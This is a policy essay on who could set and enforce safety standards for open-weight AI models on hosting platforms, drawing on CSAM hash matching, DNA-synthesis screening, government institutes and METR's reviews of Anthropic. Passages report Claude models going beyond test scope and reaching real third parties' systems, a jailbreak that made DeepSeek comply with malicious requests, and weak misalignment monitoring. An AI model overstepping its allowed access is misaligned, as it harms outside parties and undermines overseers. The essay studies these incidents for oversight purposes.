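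Finding new images requires a classifier, a program that judges what a picture shows, and this method is more error-prone. In 2021, Google's system flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

American platforms must report abuse images that they know about, but federal law does not make them look for such images. One reason is that if Congress ordered platforms to search private accounts, courts might treat those searches as the government's own and exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as a government entity or agent, so the Fourth Amendment applied when it opened a user's private email. The Fourth Amendment is much less of an obstacle to searching public model pages, which anyone can inspect. Since 2025, the British regulator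 Ofcom has expected some high-risk file-sharing services to match uploads against lists of known abuse images. EU law forbids a general duty to monitor.

A shared list could work for models that a platform has already banned. When Civitai deleted its models of real people in 2025, it could have given Hugging Face their hashes, and Hugging Face could have automatically blocked uploads of any unaltered copies. Comparing the weights would identify lightly modified copies, as PhotoDNA does for pictures. I think this is the most practical lesson from the three schemes, because it only requires platforms to exchange information they already have.

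Checking a model against a list fails when the model is new. GLM-5.3 matched nothing on the day Z.ai released it, and somebody had to test it before anyone could say whether it belonged on a list. A match also would not settle what to do with a dual-use model. Almost nobody may lawfully possess an image of child abuse, so a platform that finds one can remove it without asking why the user has it, but there is no comparable legal definition of a forbidden hacking model.

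Anyone who tests an image model for this kind of abuse may also commit a crime by producing an illegal picture, a problem that matching avoids. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers, including AI developers and the IWF, check whether models can produce such pictures.

### How DNA suppliers check orders

A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls suppliers gatekeepers because they receive each order and decide whether to fill it. The danger of synthetic DNA became widely known in 2002, when scientists reported making a working poliovirus from it and published sequence data. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

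Industry wrote the first rules for screening DNA-synthesis orders. In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically checking orders against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this as faster and cheaper than expert review of possible matches, but less thorough. After criticism, the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. They then helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to have a human expert review every hit.

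Under voluntary guidance the US government issued in 2010, a supplier compared both the ordered DNA and the proteins it could encode with a public database. If the closest match to any stretch was a regulated pathogen or toxin, the supplier looked into the customer's identity and intended use. If doubts remained, it could contact the FBI. A scientist with a good reason to want a worrying sequence could therefore still get it.

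The targets came from existing lists of organisms that people could not possess or export without permission. In 2010 officials declined to add other dangerous sequences because scientists could not reliably predict harm from a sequence alone. In updated guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) recommended extending screening to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Several commenters on an earlier draft had found its definition of these sequences ambiguous.

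Standards for AI models face the same difficulty at an earlier stage. DNA suppliers could start with a short list of items the law already controlled and expand it as the science improved, but hosting platforms have no such list of models.

Screening also costs money, and expert review has become a larger share of the price of an order as DNA has become cheaper. A DNA supplier can add some of that cost to the customer's bill, but most models are free to download, so a hosting platform usually has no bill to add it to.

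### Tests in which risky orders got through

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders, Epstein and colleagues report. The industry objected that the buyer was a legitimate researcher, so a supplier might reasonably have approved the sale after checking. That objection is fair if the supplier checked the customer but less reassuring if it never noticed what it was selling, and a shipment alone does not show which happened.

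Screening software has improved since then. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look different. All four had recently been updated to detect such redesigns. Two reliably detected even short fragments, and further upgrades improved the others. Another system, SecureDNA, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so it reveals neither the customer's research nor a list of dangerous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a trial on 67 million nucleotides (the units of DNA) from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

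Good screening software doesn't help if suppliers don't use it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

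### The DNA rules in 2026

An official advisory board recommended in 2006 that recipients of federal funding be required to buy from suppliers that screen. The government did not adopt the idea until 2024, under Executive Order 14110, which also led to NTIA's consultation on open weights, and even then suppliers only had to declare that they complied. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

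The new policy requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will set the standards and verify the screening systems, while HHS will publish the list of suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the system with simulated attacks, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

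The policy still doesn't cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private buyers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but they don't have to. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend the rules to the private market.

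王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get enough money for its new work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could still divide an order among several suppliers. This loophole matters little for a platform that hosts AI models, because a user can get a complete model in one download. But the platform would depend on NIST much as DNA screening does if the agency also wrote its safety standard.

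Screening rules vary widely in other countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes a proposed EU law that would make screening compulsory, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Britain's guidance is voluntary, New Zealand's bill has stalled, and China and India have no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules can influence foreign suppliers because the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA.

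### Why model downloads are harder to control

A DNA supplier ships a physical product to an address. It can hold a shipment while it investigates, and it can refuse any later order. A platform can do something similar by gating a model, but if one approved user publishes the weights, anyone can make perfect copies for free. Copying DNA requires a laboratory, some skill and a physical sample.

The closest parallel to a downloaded model is a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. It covers only new machines, and it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer buybacks or trade-ins for existing ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about misuse of the many machines already in laboratories,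 according to 王's summary of a report in *Science*. An equivalent rule for AI would require ordinary computers to block certain weights from running, but users can choose or rewrite the software that loads a model.

DNA-synthesis companies can also check their customers more easily than model-hosting platforms can. Most people with a good reason to order a pathogen's genes work at an institution that can vouch for them. The lawful users of a strong programming model include students, hobbyists and independent security researchers, many of whom have no such institution. A platform that required institutional affiliation would exclude many legitimate users.

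The US government can change DNA-synthesis suppliers' behavior because its grantees are valuable customers. If it told grantees to download AI models only from platforms that screen them, Hugging Face might screen models to protect its business with universities and companies. A site such as CivArchive, which exists partly to preserve models that other platforms have removed, would have little to lose by not screening.

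Trying to buy dangerous DNA is also riskier for an attacker than looking for a banned model. Monrad and colleagues want suppliers and governments to keep attackers unsure which companies would let a dangerous order through, so that every attempt might lead to a report to the authorities. Someone looking for a banned model can search a dozen sites without giving a name and learn within minutes which ones still have it.

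## The record of the bodies that could set the safety standards

The new US policy on synthetic DNA divides screening work among NIST, HHS and the suppliers. Nobody has divided the work this way for AI models, and proposals to leave it to "standards bodies" or "independent auditors" often merge five tasks that need different skills and powers.

| Task | What somebody has to decide | Who has come closest to doing it for open-weight models |
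|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard | How dangerous a model may be, and under what test conditions | NIST, in draft guidance for developers |
| Testing models | Whether a particular model meets the standard | CAISI, Britain's AISI and companies such as Irregular |
| Certifying testers | Whose results count | California, which will start by 2028 |
| Reporting violations | Which models on a platform break the rules | Users, journalists, and groups such as AI Forensics |
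| Enforcing | Whether to restrict a model, remove it or fine someone | Platforms, and a few regulators such as Australia's eSafety |

Testing a model and deciding how much risk is acceptable are separate tasks, though people often confuse them. Irregular, a security company, could show that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, but it has no authority to decide for everyone else whether three is too many for a public platform. Combining the tasks can also create a conflict of interest, because a company that writes the standard and sells the test has a reason to write a standard that favors its own test.

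A body that takes on these tasks needs technical expertise and independence from the companies it judges. It also has to keep up with new releases, handle dangerous information safely and answer to the public for its mistakes.

### Government institutes

NIST has set measurement standards for more than a century, and companies trust it partly because it does not regulate them. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) explains how organizations can identify and manage risks, but it has no pass mark. NIST's July 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models is closer to what a hosting platform would need. It advises developers to predict a model's dangerous abilities, decide how much risk they will accept, measure the risk, and release the model only if the risk is within that limit. A January 2025 revision added advice on open models. But each developer sets its own limit,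 so two laboratories could follow the guidance and make opposite decisions about similar models.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, GitHub wanted the government to use the institute's consortium of companies and researchers to consolidate best practices. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, and that September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

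These refusal rates matter less for a decision about hosting than CAISI's measurements of hacking ability. The Commerce Secretary, whose department promotes American technology abroad, presented the DeepSeek results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may be accurate, but a platform with users around the world would find a CAISI standard easier to adopt if the agency tested American open models just as often and published unflattering results about them.

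CAISI's three-week assessments are fast for a government agency but too slow for a platform that has to decide on the day a model arrives whether to list it.

Britain's AISI has similar expertise, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so that others can repeat them. Neither institute can block a release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a serious mistake AISI made. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. AISI published a report on the incident on August 4, 2026, and no longer enables internet access by default.

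Private testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to third parties' systems during tests built by one evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Tests of open-weight models with their refusals removed carry the same risk. Anyone who certifies testers should therefore check how the testers contain models as well as how they score them.

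### Formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have long experience getting rival companies and countries to agree on standards. Their joint standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requires an organization to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records. Auditors can certify that an organization complies, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that employ those auditors. ISO and IEC therefore have a record in certifying testers. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organization, so a well-run company could earn one and still release a model that builds browser exploits.

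The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not general-purpose models, so the finished standards would not help Hugging Face decide whether to list GLM-5.3.

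Standards committees take years partly because their members must reach consensus. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in hacking ability, so a limit that took three years to negotiate would be badly out of date by the time it appeared. ISO and its counterparts are better suited to matters that change slowly, such as how testers should record their methods or what qualifications testers need. ISO also charges for most of its standards, which would be a nuisance for hobbyists who upload models.

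### Industry groups and voluntary pledges

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes technical reports on testing for biological and hacking risks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Hosting platforms could learn a lot from this information, much of which is not public. But several members earn their money from closed models, and a strict standard for open weights would hurt their competitors.

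The Chinese laboratories behind the leading open-weight models don't belong to the forum, but Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to decide for themselves what level of risk would be intolerable, as they would under NIST's draft, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

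MLCommons released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark gives a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including weapons and child exploitation, and uses other AI models to judge the answers. It grades the model from "Poor" to "Excellent" based on how often its answers are unacceptable. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. This design is good for comparing chatbots but works less well for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals that earned the grade.

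The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, works on file integrity. Under its model-signing specification, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a model, and users can check that nobody has changed the files since. This check could expose a fake copy of a Llama model, but it doesn't test what a model can do, so a signed copy of GLM-5.3 would pass despite its hacking abilities.

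The Partnership on AI has dealt more directly with open releases. The 2023 version of its deployment guidance advised developers of the most capable models to start with staged or restricted access before considering an open release. The group has useful experience negotiating such advice, but it doesn't test models and can't penalize companies that ignore its guidance.

The most specific promise by a hosting platform concerns child sexual abuse material. In April 2024, Civitai and nine other companies signed Safety by Design principles drawn up by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They agreed to minimize hosting third-party models that generate this material and to have clear rules against such models. Hugging Face was not among the first signatories. Thorn has published progress reports, but these rely largely on information from the companies, so they are weaker evidence than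 an inspection would be.

| Standard or pledge | What it covers | Usefulness for open weights | Adoption by hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI | Sets no limit on a model's abilities | Amazon has a certificate for Bedrock, a service that runs open and closed models |
| AILuminate | Answers to harmful prompts | Users can undo the tested behavior | Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai don't require it |
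| OpenSSF model signing | Whether files have changed since signing | Works for any weights | NVIDIA signs its own models in its NGC catalog |
| Partnership on AI guidance | How to release and monitor a model | Addresses open releases, without test limits | Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai don't require it |
| Safety by Design | Steps against child abuse material | Covers models that outsiders upload | Civitai signed, as did GitHub's owner, Microsoft |

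None of these gives a platform a limit on hacking or biological ability that it could apply to an upload.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, has examined Anthropic's claims about risk in unusual detail. Anthropic's models are closed, but the case is a good guide to what outside evaluators can find out. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The previous rating was "very low," according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog.

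Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

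METR could establish all this by reading, because a careful reader with the internal version can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the public version leaves out anything important. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not confirm its facts. The blog post mentions that Anthropic itself had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage. A reviewer who reads only the company's documents would probably miss such a gap too.

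Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. The veto still weakens the arrangement as a public safeguard, because if a company suppresses its worst reviews, the published ones will make it look safer than it is.

The terms changed on October 15, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, but it can still redact confidential information.

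With this wider access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The public could check less of the evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to report that the redactions existed and whether they mattered to its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR about much of what was removed.

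Outside review has also changed what Anthropic does. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its finding that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, along with an updated review that accounted for the company's planned changes. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts its first search had missed and then discovered the last of its four cybersecurity incidents.

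METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It also depends on companies volunteering. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a company that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

An evaluator has more freedom with an open-weight model because the developer can't block testing once the weights are released. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation only to test the model before release or to examine its training. OpenAI cooperated before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. It trained versions of the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it, and METR reviewed the method. A platform could ask for a similar review before listing the most capable new models.

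### Government-licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a way to turn voluntary evaluators into regulators. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators whose methods could achieve them. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licenses of those that failed.

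Under the plan, elected governments still decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists do the technical work. A private firm can hire these specialists faster than a ministry can and pay them better.

Critics object that developers would shop for the most lenient regulator. Suppose failing an inspection costs a developer $10 million, and one regulator fails 20% of models while another fails 5%. A developer with an average model would save an expected $1.5 million by choosing the lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had an incentive to be lenient because the banks that paid them to rate mortgage securities could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

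Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would supervise the regulators. A regulator that attracted customers by being lenient would get bad results, lose its license and then lose all its customers. I find this persuasive for harms that are common enough to count, such as fraud or fake nude images, but much less so for disasters. If one regulator's customers caused a disaster once every 50 years on average and another's once every 100 years, the government would need many decades to tell the two apart.

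For rare harms, the government would have to test the regulators directly. It could send each regulator models it already knew were dangerous and see which models the regulator approved, much as NIST plans to test DNA screening with simulated attacks. The government would need its own experts to do this, which would make the plan somewhat less appealing.

California considered a voluntary version of the idea in SB 813. Under the bill State Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed in 2025, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), in *SB 813 (McNerney)*, warned of a "race to the bottom" because certifiers competing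 for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. The attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan, and certifiers would have audited their own independence.

Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise. If Fathom was right, developers would have had few lenient certifiers to choose from, but the state would also have struggled to dismiss a bad certifier because there might have been no replacement.

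Supporters, including several academics, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could adapt faster. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also favored a voluntary scheme, but warned lawmakers not to decide too early who should certify companies' good faith. TechNet wanted the state to build on established bodies such as ISO. The Consumer Attorneys of California thought the legal shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had followed a good standard. McNerney agreed to weaken the shield and add rules on conflicts of interest.

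By the summer of 2026, the bill had become more ambitious in other ways. It called for a seven-member state commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the commission and both standards before the final vote. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the governor signed it on September 9.

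The final law mainly covers the certification of testers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations. A developer may pay the organization that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence.

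SB 813 therefore won't test Hadfield and Clark's plan, which depends on compulsory inspection and on outcomes chosen by the government. Developers also have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, because they have so little to gain from a favorable audit. That could change if other laws create demand for audits, as Illinois's requirement for large developers will from 2028. The ban on payments that depend on an audit's results is sensible, but an auditor may still be lenient with a customer to keep its business. The state could weaken that incentive by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

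The law could give Hugging Face a way to decide whose test results to accept. The platform could require a report from a designated organization before it listed a very capable model. Z.ai or Meta could afford a report, but someone who uploads an altered copy anonymously would not pay for one, so the platform would still have to trace such copies itself.

### Platforms' own standards and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

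A platform can enforce its own standard faster than anyone else because it controls the listing, and it already has the download records. But it loses developers and users when strict rules drive them to another site. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face adds conflicts of interest.

Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention program, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of $150 million, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026).

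Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models "from every model builder" and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. DW reports that Clément Delangue wants to keep running an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team." Huang's promise is mainly about competition, but taken literally, it leaves little room to turn any model builder away on safety grounds. He did not describe any outside body that would enforce it.

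Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it benefits when more people download them. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and is the platform's largest contributor of open models and data. If Hugging Face adopted a safety standard, it would have to apply the standard to Nvidia, its owner. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* also reports that Nvidia has warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could harm its business.

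Nvidia also has an interest in restricting some models. It has invested nearly $50 billion in laboratories that develop advanced models (Fortune, 2026), and some of them compete with the models on Hugging Face. If Nvidia owned the platform, it could use a vague safety rule to delay a rival's release. The US Justice Department is already asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and let it hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Antitrust officials could make the openness promise a binding condition of the sale, but they should then leave room for safety rules that apply equally to everyone.

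The purchase could also improve screening. At the prices assumed earlier, testing 30,000 models would cost about $26 million, or 17% of Hugging Face's annual revenue. Nvidia could easily afford that, and Huang listed safety and model evaluation among the things it could improve. Security would also need attention, particularly if the platform stored detailed results on dangerous models. OpenAI said two of its models were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

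These conflicts are a good reason for someone outside Hugging Face to write the standard and handle appeals. They are a weaker reason to take enforcement away from the company, because no outside body can restrict a model on its site as quickly. If Hugging Face published every removal and the rule behind it, outsiders could see whether it treated Nvidia's models more leniently than others.

### Whether the answer should vary by sector

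NTIA asked whether the role of outside bodies should vary by sector. For hosting platforms, it makes more sense to vary that role by type of harm, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any sector when its developer uploads it. A hospital, a bank and a criminal can all use the same weights. Each industry's regulator can supervise what companies build with them. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can require evidence that a diagnostic product based on Llama works, wherever the manufacturer downloaded Llama.

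The hotlines that maintain fingerprint lists of child sexual abuse material are well suited to test image models for it where the law allows. Testing for fake nudes of adults is simple enough for a small organization, as AI Forensics showed with nine image editors. Platforms could accept reports from many such groups and check them quickly.

Testing models for hacking ability requires more specialized testers, but several already exist in government and business. They can publish much of their work and check one another's results by running the same public weights. There is still no limit on how much hacking ability is acceptable. A government should set one, because doing so requires weighing the models' danger against their value to programmers and defenders.

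Tests for biological weapons risks need the most secrecy. A realistic test may contain information that would help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass it if they saw the questions. A government institute with security-cleared staff is therefore better suited to run these tests than a platform or a private regulator that competes for customers. The public would see only the verdict and a general description of the method, so a legislative committee or an inspector with the right clearance would have to check the institute's work.
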